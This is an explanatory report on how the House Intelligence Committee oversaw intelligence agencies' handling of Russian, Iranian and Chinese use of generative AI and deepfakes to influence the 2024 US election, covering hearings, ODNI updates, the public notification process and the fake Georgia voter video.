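# House Intelligence Committee oversight of foreign use of generative AI in the 2024 US election

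## The committee, the agencies it oversees and the threat they were watching

The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence (HPSCI) oversees the country's intelligence agencies for the US House of Representatives. In 2024 its chairman was Mike Turner, an Ohio Republican, and its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party, was Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat. That year's presidential election was the first since generative AI, software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request, came into wide use. The agencies were already watching Russia, Iran and China try to sway American voters. The committee, which ran no operations against those efforts itself, was responsible for learning what the agencies knew, questioning how they were handling it and seeing that they warned the public.

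The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, described the threat in a series of short unclassified updates. ODNI's *100 Days Until Election 2024* (2024), published in late July, put Russia first and said Moscow was backing a presidential candidate, whom the update did not name, while trying to weaken confidence in the vote. In early September, ODNI's *60 Days Until Election 2024* (2024) said Russia favored former President Donald Trump over Vice President Kamala Harris, and linked this to Russia's wish to erode American support for Ukraine. Iranian operatives, by contrast, denigrated Trump and hacked his campaign, probably because Iranian leaders feared an outcome that would raise tensions with Washington. China stayed out of the presidential race but worked against candidates for lower offices whom it saw as threats to its core interests.

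### The duty to inform

The House created the committee on July 14, 1977, according to the notes to House *Rule X* (2017). Before the 1970s Congress had mostly trusted the intelligence agencies to regulate themselves. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* traces the change to press reports that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War and been active around national elections in Chile. In 1978 President Jimmy Carter ordered the agencies to keep the new House committee and its Senate counterpart "fully and currently informed", and Congress soon wrote the phrase into law.

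The U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* now requires the Director of National Intelligence and the agency heads to volunteer information about their activities, including significant failures, and to hand over whatever material either committee requests for its work. Both duties apply only so far as they are consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods from unauthorized disclosure. But under a neighboring provision, nobody may refuse the committees information by arguing that giving it to them would itself be an unauthorized disclosure, as PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3091*, an annotated copy of the law, explains.

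The law calls for written reports on significant failures and significant planned activities, but it does not entitle members to an in-person briefing where they could question an analyst.

### What the committee could do, and what secrecy took away

Open hearings are the part of the committee's oversight that the public sees. In March 2024, at the committee's *2024 Annual Threat Assessment* hearing (2024), the heads of the main agencies testified on a live broadcast. Turner reminded everyone that the session was entirely unclassified, so members had to save questions that relied on classified information for a closed session that afternoon. The House Intelligence Committee's *Rules of the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence for the 118th Congress* (2023) also limit questioning, ordinarily giving each member five minutes with a witness.

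The same rules close every briefing to the public and forbid members to reveal the substance of a closed event, "whether classified or not", including what their colleagues asked. Closed briefings allow franker talk, but an outsider cannot tell from a sparse public record whether the committee was idle or busy.

Members can also write to an agency and publish the letter, though they cannot include what they learned in closed session. Agencies have a legal duty to provide information, and the committee can ultimately subpoena it. Only the full committee, by vote, or the chairman, after consulting the ranking member, can authorize a subpoena, and an investigation needs the chairman's approval. As ranking member in 2024, Himes could therefore ask agencies for information but could not by himself compel them to provide it.

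Public statements are quicker but weaker, because a member with access to classified reporting can draw attention to a public warning but can add very little to it. The day after ODNI's July update, Himes (2024) praised the agencies for their openness and urged Americans to stay vigilant in *Himes Statement on ODNI Election Security Update*. Everything in the statement about Russia came from assessments that had already been published.

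The annual intelligence authorization bill goes further, since Congress can use it to create offices and require reports. But as the Congressional Research Service points out, the appropriations committees control the actual money, and most of the intelligence budget is classified, which makes it hard to debate openly.

The one formal way around this is for any member to ask the committee to bring a matter to the attention of the whole House. The committee must then meet as soon as practicable. It can notify the House by recorded vote, and must then consider whether to seek a closed session or begin public disclosure. This procedure is cumbersome to start in the last weeks of a campaign over a video that may stop spreading within two days.

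### Who did what in 2024

Within ODNI, the lead belonged to the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which brought together intelligence on foreign influence and election threats. Congress created it in December 2019 through an authorization act, and it opened in September 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Intelligence Community’s Foreign Malign Influence Center* (2024). Its analysts come from across the intelligence community, as officials call the agencies collectively. By law it must give Congress assessments and warnings, and report to the intelligence committees at least once a year. It also housed the Election Threats Executive, the official who coordinated the agencies' election work, and ran the procedure for deciding whom to notify about a foreign operation. (A later Director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that she would dissolve the Center.)

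The National Intelligence Council, also part of ODNI, leads the longer assessments that all the agencies contribute to. One example is its *Foreign Threats to US Elections After Voting Ends in 2024* (2024), a memorandum dated October 8 that ODNI released about a week later with large parts redacted. Committee members could expect to see more of such a document than the public did, but could not disclose the redacted passages.

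Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate's intelligence committee that the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led the effort to secure the election, with her office in support (Haines, 2024, *DNI Haines Opening Statement as Delivered to the SSCI*). The FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, set up in 2017, dealt with covert foreign influence operations. State and local officials who suspected that a recording was fake and tied to a foreign actor could ask for help through the FBI, and the intelligence agencies had a group of media-forensics specialists for such work. CISA helped these officials, who run American elections, protect their systems.

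CISA belongs to the Department of Homeland Security and is not an intelligence agency. The committee's rules give its subcommittee on the "National Intelligence Enterprise" oversight of ODNI and of the *intelligence components* of Homeland Security and the FBI. CISA, the agency most directly concerned with voting machines, was therefore at the margins of the committee's jurisdiction, though members could invite its officials to brief them.

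No intelligence agency had the job of finding out whether foreign propaganda changed anyone's vote. The National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021) explains that the agencies study foreign actors' intentions, capabilities and actions, and do not analyze American public opinion. After an election, the Justice and Homeland Security departments report on the effects of foreign interference on election infrastructure, parties and campaigns, but not on whether false stories persuaded voters.

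### Influence, interference and two test cases

ODNI's main reassurance in September 2024 was that the agencies had seen no foreign actor trying to *interfere* in the conduct of the election, although they had seen foreign *influence*.

In its assessment of the 2020 election, the National Intelligence Council defined election influence broadly, as overt or covert efforts by foreign governments or their agents to affect an election, including its candidates, parties, voters and processes. It defined interference as the subset of those efforts aimed at the technical side of an election: registering voters, casting and counting ballots, and reporting results. The Foreign Malign Influence Center's *FMI Primer* (October 2024) treats the two as separate, defining influence as efforts to shape outcomes or undermine democratic processes, and interference as efforts to degrade or disrupt the country's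 ability to hold an election.

Suppose a Russian firm builds a website that looks like a local newspaper and runs an invented story about a candidate taking bribes. Readers may think worse of the candidate, but voting and ballot counting go ahead as usual. This is influence under either definition, and ODNI listed sites posing as legitimate news outlets among Russia's influence methods.

Now suppose the same firm spreads a post saying that the polls open at noon, when they open at seven. The post touches no machine or voter roll and, like the fake newspaper, works by changing what people believe. Yet its purpose is to stop people from voting, which counts as interference under the Council's definition unless "technical aspects" means only systems and equipment. The Center's wording is no easier to apply. One post hardly degrades a nation's ability to hold an election, but many such posts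 in one county on election morning might disrupt the vote there. Interference seems the better label, because the post is aimed at the act of voting rather than at an opinion. But ODNI was looking especially for cyber or physical disruption of election infrastructure, so an official could reasonably have classified the post as influence. A finding of "no interference" therefore does not by itself rule out foreign lies about when or how to vote.

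In 2024, stealing a campaign's emails counted as influence, even if the thief broke into a computer to get them. So did falsely claiming to have tampered with the vote, which officials call "perception hacking". Politicians used the terms less carefully. At the March hearing, Himes spoke of past "interference efforts by Russia, China, and Iran", although the Council had found no foreign attempt to alter the technical process in 2020 and had judged that China did not deploy interference efforts.

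### What generative AI offers an influence operation

Generative AI most obviously helps foreign operators with language. A Russian or Iranian operator who writes awkward English can get fluent English from a language model, then ask for the same message in Spanish or in the idiom of a particular town. One person can also produce a hundred variants of an article or comment, which once took a team of writers. Haines told senators in May 2024 that AI let foreign actors produce tailored messages that seemed authentic, more efficiently and at greater scale. She added that it lowered the cost of fairly sophisticated operations and made it harder to attribute content to a particular foreign actor.

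Deepfakes are AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video that show a person saying or doing something they did not. Haines gave an example from Slovakia, where a fake recording appeared online two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023. In it, a candidate seemed to talk to a journalist about rigging the vote. People quickly showed it to be false, but the correction had trouble spreading because Slovak law restricts campaigning and media commentary in the 48 hours before polls open. The candidate lost narrowly. Haines did not claim that the recording decided the result, and its timing may have mattered as much as the technology.

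The Foreign Malign Influence Center called AI an "accelerant", which seems about right, since the software speeds up production but does not supply an audience. In July 2024, ODNI was still describing foreign actors who relied on Americans, some of them unwitting, to spread their messages and lend them credibility. Some convincing fakes need no AI, because a staged video takes only actors and ordinary editing.

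### The 2020 briefing dispute

All of the committee's tools depend on the agencies talking to it. In late August 2020, when Democrats controlled the House and Trump was president, Director of National Intelligence John Ratcliffe announced that ODNI would replace its in-person election security briefings to Congress with written assessments.

The Hill's *Schiff asks intel officials to brief House panel on election security threats* reports that Ratcliffe promised to keep Congress "fully and currently informed, as required by the law", but refused to repeat an earlier round of briefings for all members of Congress because, he complained, information from them had leaked. Adam Schiff, then the committee's chairman, and House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called the decision a "shocking abdication" of a legal duty and threatened to use the House's full powers to compel compliance. Schiff also formally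 asked ODNI officials by name, along with the FBI, CISA and others, to attend a classified briefing on September 17. Marco Rubio, the Republican who chaired the Senate's intelligence committee, said Ratcliffe had promised that his panel would still get its briefings in person.

The leak complaint deserved to be taken seriously, because agencies share less with people they expect to talk, and a briefing for all 535 members of Congress is hard to keep secret. But according to The Hill, much of what angered Ratcliffe was public statements by leading Democrats, who alleged that ODNI was publicly presenting Russia, China and Iran as equal threats when classified briefings had shown Russia to be the worst. If they were right, the supposed leak also exposed a misleading public account. Members could not prove concealment without describing what they had heard in the classified briefings.

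Later evidence gives the Democrats' suspicion some support. The National Intelligence Council concluded with high confidence that Russia had worked to denigrate Joe Biden, and that China had considered influence efforts to change the presidential result but not deployed them. The Council's senior officer for cyber issues dissented in part, judging that China took some steps against Trump. In January 2021 the intelligence community's ombudsman found "undue influence" on how ODNI had produced and distributed its assessments, according to a commentary in Defense One (2021). None of this proves that Ratcliffe ended the briefings to hide something, but it does mean there was a problem for an overseer to find. Written summaries make such a problem harder to find, because readers cannot ask the analyst what an editor removed.

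Ratcliffe could also plausibly say he was obeying the law, since written updates inform Congress too. The committee could respond with a subpoena and perhaps a court fight, but only about two months remained before the vote.

Relations were much warmer in 2024. Turner opened the March hearing by thanking Haines and CIA Director William Burns for making sure members had the information they needed. In September, ODNI officials told reporters that members of Congress were receiving regular briefings, according to CyberScoop's *Intel officials expect more foreign influence efforts leading up to Election Day* (2024). That access depended a good deal on Haines's willingness to give it. Congress had last amended the reporting duty in 2010, so she had the same discretion over the form of a briefing that Ratcliffe had had.

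## What the committee asked the agencies and what it was told

On June 13, 2019, more than five years before the 2024 vote, Schiff chaired an open committee hearing on AI fakes. Beavers (2019), in *House Intel to take first major deep dive into threat of 'deepfakes'*, called it one of the first in Congress to focus on the subject. The witnesses were academics and other experts. The transcript, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (House Intelligence Committee, 2019), lists sixteen members as present. They included Ratcliffe, who stopped ODNI's in-person election briefings a little over a year later, when he was Director of National Intelligence.

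In his opening statement, Schiff (2019) recalled that his main fear during the 2016 campaign, when Russia was releasing stolen documents, was that the Russians would slip forgeries in among the real ones. A forged email in a genuine leak is hard to rebut because the victim has to dispute it while admitting that most of the leak is authentic. Schiff said the damage would be done even if the victim eventually exposed the forgery.

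Members also had a recent, cruder example in an altered video of House Speaker Pelosi. AP's *'Deepfakes' called new election threat, with no easy fix* (2019) reports that experts offered the committee no general solution. CBS News' *House holds hearing on "deepfakes" and artificial intelligence amid national security concerns* reports that Schiff wanted social media companies to adopt policies immediately, before fakes spread in the 2020 campaign. Himes said in a statement (Office of Congressman Jim Himes, 2019) that the government had to work out how to respond to malicious AI content without infringing free speech, and that he was sure this hearing would not be the last.

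Five of the members who attended in 2019 were also at the annual threat hearing on March 12, 2024: Himes, Joaquin Castro, Raja Krishnamoorthi, Brad Wenstrup and Rick Crawford. All five spoke, and none asked about deepfakes.

### Two mentions of generative AI

The March hearing ran for almost three hours. Haines and Burns testified alongside FBI Director Christopher Wray and the heads of the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Generative AI came up by name twice, both times before the questioning began.

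Himes was the first to raise generative AI, saying in his opening remarks that this would be the first general election in the era of the technology. He said it could create realistic video, photos, audio and text at a scale and sophistication "unimaginable just a year ago". He added, "We need to be ready," and then moved on to threats from within the country.

Haines discussed generative AI in a few sentences of a long statement on worldwide threats. She said governments and others running influence operations no longer needed to master a new language to produce believable false content. She said the danger was especially great in a year with more than 60 elections around the world. She did not say whether the agencies had seen Russia, Iran or China use the technology on American voters.

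It was an obvious question to ask her, but none of the 21 members who had a turn to speak asked it, according to the House Intelligence Committee's transcript. AI in general came up a few more times in passing, mostly as a technology China wanted. Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, complained that policymakers did not discuss biology with the same urgency as AI.

### Himes's three questions

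Himes came closest. After speaking about the southern border for a few minutes, he used the rest of his time to discuss foreign efforts to sway the election. He said he had three questions: what the threat looked like, what the agencies were doing about it, and how they would respect free speech while doing it.

Himes had brought a poster to illustrate the first. It showed four fake online newspapers: D.C. Weekly, the New York News Daily, the Chicago Chronicle and the Miami Chronicle. The New York Times had reported on them the week before. Himes said the Times was a little hazy about exactly who was responsible but attributed the sites to Russians, who had mixed local news with Kremlin propaganda. He asked for specifics on what else Americans should expect to see.

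Haines mostly answered by describing Russia's conduct in earlier elections. In 2020, she said, Russian operatives had disparaged mail-in voting, played up alleged irregularities and accused the Democratic Party of fraud. In 2022 they tailored messages to particular groups of voters, probably in part to weaken American support for Ukraine. They also worked through commercial firms and other intermediaries. When she turned to the agencies' response, Himes stopped her and asked again what the threat looked like. At his prompting, she then agreed that Russia had long tried to discredit American elections, and the panel confirmed that it knew of no material evidence of rigging in the previous seven years.

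Pressed for more, Haines said that foreign operatives stoke division by finding a real dispute in American society and amplifying it. She added that the impact of their work was hard to identify because they were largely worsening a division that already existed. No member followed up on this, though it was probably the most useful remark about influence that morning. If the agencies could not easily separate foreign influence from a dispute Americans were already having, they would have at least as much trouble measuring what AI had added to that influence.

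The members were only partly responsible for the gap, since Himes had asked an open question and Haines, who had brought up AI less than an hour earlier, could have done so again. But the poster gave the members an ideal opportunity to ask about AI. Researchers have found that the people behind D.C. Weekly used generative AI to produce its articles, so Himes was holding up an example of what he had warned about in his opening remarks, apparently without knowing it. Asking how the sites' operators produced so many articles might have revealed this, or at least shown whether the agencies knew.

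Haines answered his second question, about what the agencies were doing, by describing how they were organized. ODNI had the Foreign Malign Influence Center, with its Election Threats Executive, and since 2022 a senior officer on the National Intelligence Council who led analysis of foreign influence on elections. The intelligence agencies identified foreign operations and passed what they found largely to the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, which acted on it. Members learned from this who was responsible, but not how well the system worked. Nobody asked how long the agencies took to warn anyone after spotting a fake newspaper, or at what point they would tell the public.

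### The actor and not the content

For the third question, Himes gave Wray 90 seconds to explain why Americans should trust the FBI not to trample on their speech. Wray replied that the bureau looked at the actor, not the content, and did not want to be the arbiter of truth. He said it looked for the "hidden hand" of a foreign adversary, such as an account that claimed to belong to an American but belonged to a foreign intelligence service, and then alerted "the right people".

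He made an exception for lies about when and where to vote. Because these could be a crime, the FBI would investigate them, and it would also alert election officials so they could correct the false information. The FBI would therefore look into the false post about polling hours in the earlier example, whoever wrote it.

Under Wray's rule, a fake recording of a candidate is a matter for the FBI if a Russian intelligence officer made it, but the FBI leaves an identical recording by an American prankster alone unless it breaks some law. It makes no difference whether the maker used AI or hired an impressionist. The rule is a sensible safeguard for free speech because it keeps the bureau from ruling on what Americans may say about a candidate.

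The rule depends on attribution, the judgment that a particular foreign actor is behind the content. Two months later Haines told senators that AI was making attribution harder. An agency that acts only after identifying a foreign actor will act later, or not at all, when that actor is harder to identify. Wray could reasonably have answered that investigators often trace an operation through its accounts, payments and servers, which a more convincing fake does little to conceal. But the committee did not ask him about this.

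### What the other members wanted to know

Turner made the sharpest criticism of how the government handled foreign influence, though in general terms. In his opening statement, he said that after many meetings with the agencies, the divide between foreign and domestic matters still seemed "fragmented and vague." He said it was unclear how the agencies told state, local and private partners about threats inside the country, including foreign malign influence, and he wondered whether the federal government was properly organized for the job. The same point appears in the prepared text that the House Intelligence Committee (2024) published. It applies directly to deepfakes, because a county election official who hears a suspicious recording needs to know whom to call and whether anyone will respond. In his own questions, however, Turner asked about terrorist watchlists and Ukraine.

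Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, was the only other member to ask how a foreign government might influence American voters. He asked about TikTok, then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. He and Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, had just introduced a bill to make ByteDance sell the app, and TikTok had responded with a pop-up message that prompted thousands of users, some of them children, to call Congress. Wray agreed that Beijing could use TikTok's recommendation algorithm, which decides what each user sees, to conduct influence operations, and that these operations would be extraordinarily difficult to detect.

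Krishnamoorthi then quoted the agencies' written assessment that accounts run by a Chinese propaganda arm had reportedly targeted candidates of both parties in 2022. Haines confirmed that she could not rule out Beijing using TikTok to influence the 2024 elections. But a witness can almost never rule out a future act by a foreign government, so her answer gave little indication of how likely it was. The exchange did address control over who sees a message, which generative AI does not provide.

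Most of the morning's hearing was about other subjects. Himes's questioning about the election takes up about six of the transcript's 107 pages. Several Republicans pressed the witnesses on the border, and one, Mike Garcia of California, complained after nearly two hours that he had heard very little about it. Members of both parties asked about Ukraine and the war in Gaza. Others defended Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants.

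These were reasonable priorities for March. Section 702 was due to expire on April 19, military aid to Ukraine was stalled in Congress, and Burns said Ukrainian troops were running out of ammunition. The election was almost eight months away. An annual hearing on worldwide threats, with about five minutes for most members, also left little time to examine any one of them closely.

Some exchanges concerned the committee's own access to information. Crawford, an Arkansas Republican, said that when the committee asked the FBI for its experts on foreign spying, it got analysts with approved talking points. Even in secure sessions, he said, witnesses had deferred to headquarters or suggested that members were not cleared for the answer. Wray said this concerned him greatly and promised that his staff would follow up. Wenstrup, who led the committee's oversight work, accused the FBI of blocking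 his inquiry into its handling of a 2017 shooting at a congressional baseball practice, and reminded Wray of the legal duty to keep the committee informed.

Although neither complaint was about elections or AI, both matter when weighing the closed briefings of 2024. The FBI was the agency responsible for investigating covert foreign influence operations, and a closed briefing is much less useful if the briefer will not go beyond a script. Turner had thanked Haines and Burns at the start of the hearing, but relations with the FBI were evidently worse.

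### The closed briefings

The committee adjourned at 12:54 p.m. to continue in closed session that afternoon. While discussing foreign threats to the election, Himes had also announced a classified update at the "working level" for the following week. Members would therefore have two early chances to privately ask questions they had not raised in the public session.

On August 21, after the agencies had blamed Iran for cyberattacks on both presidential campaigns, Turner and Himes issued a joint statement through the House Intelligence Committee. They called for more vigilance, praised the agencies' work, and said they had scheduled a classified update for the full committee in September. The statement had some value after the partisan quarrel of 2020 because it came jointly from a Republican chairman and a Democratic ranking member.

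The statement did not mention AI, and neither did Himes's July 30 statement on ODNI's election security update, which YubaNet (2024) reprinted in full. The omission in August was a missed opportunity. Iranian hackers had stolen material from the Trump campaign, creating a situation much like the one Schiff had described in 2019, in which a foreign government held real documents and could mix in forged ones. The tools for forging them had since improved. A sentence warning voters that some leaked documents might be fake would have disclosed nothing secret.

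In the following weeks, the House Intelligence Committee Democrats published two more statements from Himes, both responding to executive branch announcements. One addressed the Biden administration's moves against Russian operations. The other concerned the Iranian hackers who had offered stolen emails to people associated with Biden's campaign, and stressed that there was no evidence that any of those people had replied.

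### The Senate's hearing in May

The Senate Intelligence Committee held its own open hearing on the subject on May 15, 2024. Its chairman, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, presented the hearing partly as a way to educate the public, saying that Americans of every political persuasion needed to understand what was probably coming.

Generative AI was a main theme of this hearing, where Haines made her remarks on tailored messages and the Slovak recording. Senators also heard from Jen Easterly, the director of CISA. Roll Call's *Government officials warn of complex threats to US elections* (2024) reports that Easterly expected generative AI to worsen foreign efforts to undermine confidence in elections. She also said that election infrastructure had never been more secure, and that there was no evidence of malicious actors changing or deleting votes in 2018, 2020 or 2022.

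Hearing the two officials together was useful because their combined message was that AI might make lies about the voting system more convincing while the system itself stayed sound. The House panel in March consisted of intelligence chiefs and did not include CISA's director, so nobody there could speak with the same authority about voting machines.

The contrast between the two committees is easy to exaggerate. Easterly's warning about AI was a forecast, much like the one Haines had given the House, and a hearing on one topic will go deeper than a hearing on twenty. Still, the silence in March can't be excused on the grounds that the subject was unsuitable for open session. The head of ODNI was willing to discuss foreign use of generative AI publicly at the Senate hearing, when the occasion called for it, and gave a real example from abroad.

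### Section 432 and the FBI's dealings with social media companies

Turner introduced the year's intelligence authorization bill, H.R. 8512, on May 22, and the committee approved it on June 11. Two short sections of the bill concerned foreign influence.

Section 432, titled "Foreign malign influence standard operating procedures", would only require the FBI director to give the House and Senate intelligence committees the bureau's latest written procedures for dealing with social media companies. The director would have to do this within 30 days of the bill becoming law. Section 431 would require the Director of National Intelligence to hand over the equivalent guidance for every intelligence agency. Neither section mentions AI or would change how the agencies behave.

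Even so, the request made sense. When the FBI finds that a foreign intelligence service is running a fake account, it can tell the company that hosts it, and the company can investigate and decide whether to take the account down. This may be the quickest remedy for a deepfake that is spreading fast. It also poses the greatest danger to free speech, because a company may treat a tip from the FBI as an order. Wray had given the committee the principle in March. The written procedures would let members check how agents were supposed to apply it, such as whether they could pass on a suspected fake before they knew who had made it.

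Section 432 also requires the FBI to provide the document "without restrictions". The House Intelligence Committee's report on the bill does not explain the phrase, but it seems to be a response to restricted versions that members had received before. In March, Trent Kelly, a Mississippi Republican, had complained that FBI material on the baseball shooting reached members redacted or as PowerPoint slides.

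The bill came too late to help in 2024. The committee did not file its report until September 11, and the fiscal 2025 intelligence act passed after the election as part of the annual defense bill. The U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) is the final, negotiated law rather than H.R. 8512 itself. Even if it kept section 432 unchanged, the section's 30-day period could not have begun until after the election. The committee could have requested or subpoenaed the document in the spring without a new law.

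The same report has other follow-ups to the March hearing. It directs ODNI to share an advisory panel's findings on threats that cross the foreign and domestic divide, the subject of Turner's complaint. It orders a CIA-led report on Iran's covert efforts to shape attitudes online in the United States and allied countries, due by December 31, also after the vote. It also tells agencies to answer members' written questions within 60 days. French Hill, an Arkansas Republican, had never received a reply to his question about people on the terrorist watchlist. Even under the new deadline, an agency that received a question on the day the committee filed its report could have taken until November 10, five days after the election, to answer.

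### Looking for traces of the closed work

None of this shows how much attention members gave to AI in private, since they are not allowed to describe closed sessions. The committee very likely heard about foreign threats to the election more than once, given the announced briefings in March and September, but the announcements do not show what members asked, how good the answers were, or whether AI came up.

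Subjects that members care about tend to reappear in legislation, which can provide indirect evidence of their interests. Houlahan asked about biology in March, and the bill calls for a report on biotechnology. Republicans asked about watchlisted people at the border, and the committee's report orders a study and two sets of figures on them. There is no similar sign of interest in generative AI in elections. No section title in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024), the version the committee sent to the House, mentions artificial intelligence.

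This is modest evidence that the subject was not high on the committee's legislative agenda. It is weaker evidence about the briefings, since a member worried about a deepfake in October would want a phone call from the FBI, not a report the following year. The public record is a better guide to how the committee handled its other task, informing voters. Himes had described the March hearing as a "unique chance for the public to hear directly" from the intelligence chiefs, and even thorough questioning in closed sessions could not make up for questions that members did not ask there.

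The bill also has a classified annex, in which the committee gives the agencies further instructions. On June 11 the members voted 20 to 0 to close the meeting before discussing it. Castro, who had attended the deepfake hearing five years earlier, then proposed an amendment to the annex, but the members rejected it 17 to 5. The committee published the names of those who voted but not the amendment's subject.

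## How the agencies warned the public about Russian, Iranian and Chinese use of AI

Every few weeks, ODNI issued an election security update that described foreign efforts in general terms. The executive branch had a separate procedure, the notification framework, for particular operations, such as a fake video spreading in the last days of a campaign. The committee had no part in running either, but its members could question the officials who did.

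### From a tip to a public warning

The procedure begins when an analyst nominates a piece of intelligence for review. Anyone in a "cross-cleared group of analysts" can do this, according to an FBI official's testimony quoted in a House Judiciary Committee (2024) letter to Haines. This low threshold suits fakes that spread quickly, because waiting for more proof leaves reviewers less time.

According to ODNI's *Overview of the Process for the Executive Branch to Notify the Public*, ODNI then convenes a Credibility Assessment Group of experts from different intelligence agencies to judge whether the intelligence is credible. At this point officials have to choose between speed and certainty. If they blame Russia for a video that an American made, they discredit a citizen's speech and give people a reason to ignore the next warning, but if they take a week to be sure, many voters may already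 have cast their ballots.

ODNI can then send the assessment to an Experts Group of senior officials from the intelligence agencies and the Departments of Defense, Justice, Treasury and Homeland Security. The group considers whether to notify anyone, and whether to do so publicly, weighing the danger to sources and methods, how specific the information is, and whether a notification would make the operation less effective. When ODNI summarized the framework in 2019, CyberScoop reported that one key factor was whether disclosure would deter the activity or "re-amplify the adversary's message". A public FBI warning could expose millions of people to a fake that only 300 had seen, but it would do less to spread one that was already widely seen.

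If the experts favor a private notification, the FBI or Homeland Security tells the target, such as a candidate whose voice someone has cloned. This helps the candidate prepare, but it doesn't inform voters. If the experts favor a public notification, the Director of National Intelligence convenes a Leaders Group: the attorney general, the secretaries of State, Defense, Homeland Security and the Treasury, and the heads of the CIA, the FBI, CISA and the National Security Agency. The group decides whether to go public, what kind of notification to give and which agency should give it.

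Asking nine such people to agree makes a rash warning less likely, but it takes time. It protects less against a partisan warning, because in 2024 most of the nine were appointed by a president whose vice president was on the ballot. ODNI's principles forbid partisan motives and any intent to chill protected speech, but none of the groups includes anyone from outside the executive branch to check. The committee has to rely on the agencies' separate duty to inform it.

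### The briefing of two senators

Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee complained about how the framework worked in one case. On August 6, 2020, two FBI officials gave Republican Senators Charles Grassley and Ron Johnson a "defensive" briefing about Russian disinformation. Such briefings privately warn the target of a foreign operation. The senators were investigating the foreign financial connections of Hunter Biden, whose father was running for president. They said the officials mostly told them things they already knew or that were irrelevant to their inquiry. News of the briefing then leaked.

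In a letter of November 13, 2024, House Judiciary Committee Chairman Jim Jordan cited allegations that the agencies had obstructed the senators' work by falsely linking it to Russian disinformation. Jordan wanted Haines to declassify the name of the agency that had nominated the intelligence. ODNI had already given his committee the name in a classified setting but had twice refused to make it public.

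Jordan had identified a real weakness in private warnings. If one leaks, it casts public suspicion on people who cannot rebut the intelligence because they are not allowed to describe it. A public warning at least lets outsiders compare the claim with what they can see. However, the letter contains no evidence that the intelligence was wrong or that anyone nominated it for partisan reasons, and the briefing took place while Trump was president and Ratcliffe ran ODNI.

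### AI in the updates

ODNI published at least six updates between July and October 21, 2024, and said little about AI in most of them. It later said it had warned about AI in its first update, in July. But ODNI did not mention AI in its "100 days" update of July 29. It described Russian firms with "improved tools" for tailoring content, and a Chinese technology company helping Beijing's covert operations create content more efficiently. Voters would have had to guess whether either description referred to AI. On September 6, ODNI mentioned AI once, saying that Iran used it to help publish fake news articles.

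ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024), released on September 23, gave the fullest account. It reported that Russia had generated more AI content about the election than Iran or China, in text, images, audio and video. Some of this content imitated or discussed prominent Americans, and some dealt with divisive issues such as immigration. It served Russia's wider effort to help Trump and denigrate Harris. ODNI added that the extent to which the content had been released and spread varied, so Russia's content had not necessarily reached the most people.

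Iranian operatives used AI to help write social media posts and articles for websites posing as real news outlets. They wrote in English and Spanish, addressing voters across the political spectrum about the presidential candidates and disputes such as the war in Gaza.

China used AI in broader operations to improve its image and inflame arguments among Americans. Pro-China accounts had AI-generated profile pictures and used AI-generated news anchors in material on drug use, immigration and abortion. ODNI said China was not using AI in any specific operation aimed at election outcomes. But ODNI also reported that China was working against some candidates for Congress, so Beijing was evidently trying to affect some races by means other than AI.

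ODNI's update was more useful than its predecessors because it told people to expect AI content from prominent figures who shared it, from fake accounts and news sites, and in supposed leaks of sensitive material. Turner and Himes's joint statement in August had not included a similar warning about leaks. ODNI also judged that AI was improving foreign operations but had not revolutionized them.

ODNI's warning gave no figures and did not identify any Russian AI content that readers could look up. The one fake it described in any detail was a staged video in which a woman claimed that Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run. ODNI listed that video under less sophisticated methods, along with altered recordings of Harris's speeches. ODNI may have had good reasons to withhold details, such as protecting sources or avoiding publicity for the fakes, but voters were left with a general caution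 and no examples to compare with a suspicious clip.

ODNI's October updates again contained little about AI. *Election Security Update as of Early October 2024* (2024), published on October 7, covers Russian and Chinese efforts in congressional races without mentioning AI. In *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024), published two weeks later, officials expected a surge of social media posts, some of them probably "AI-generated or -enhanced". They also blamed Russia for fabricated content accusing Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, of crimes earlier in his career. They found signs of manipulation in the files but did not say whether AI was responsible.

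### The false Georgia voter

On the afternoon of October 31, ten days after that update, a 20-second video began to circulate on X. In it, a man who said he was a recent immigrant from Haiti claimed he had voted for Harris in Gwinnett County, Georgia, the day before and was on his way to vote again in Fulton County. He held up several driver's licenses.

Georgia's chief election official, Brad Raffensperger, responded that night in the Georgia Secretary of State's *Statement from Secretary Raffensperger* (2024). He called the video false and "obviously fake", and said it was probably the work of a Russian troll farm. He said CISA was investigating, and asked Elon Musk, the owner of X, and the heads of other platforms to take it down.

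Before 3 p.m. on Friday, November 1, four days before the election, ODNI, the FBI and CISA said in a joint statement that Russian influence actors had manufactured a video falsely depicting voter fraud in Georgia (ODNI, 2024). The post that had made the video popular was gone by that morning, but copies were still spreading widely, Tucker and Swenson (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *U.S. intelligence officials say video falsely depicting voter fraud in Georgia*.

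Raffensperger could move faster than the federal agencies because he only needed to show that the story was untrue, and he hedged about who was behind it. The agencies stated who was behind it without hedging, which required intelligence. They have not published who nominated the case or whether or how the nine leaders were consulted. About a day is very fast for a procedure with that many stages. Familiarity with the style probably helped, since the agencies said they had relied partly on earlier Russian videos, one of which they had attributed just a week before.

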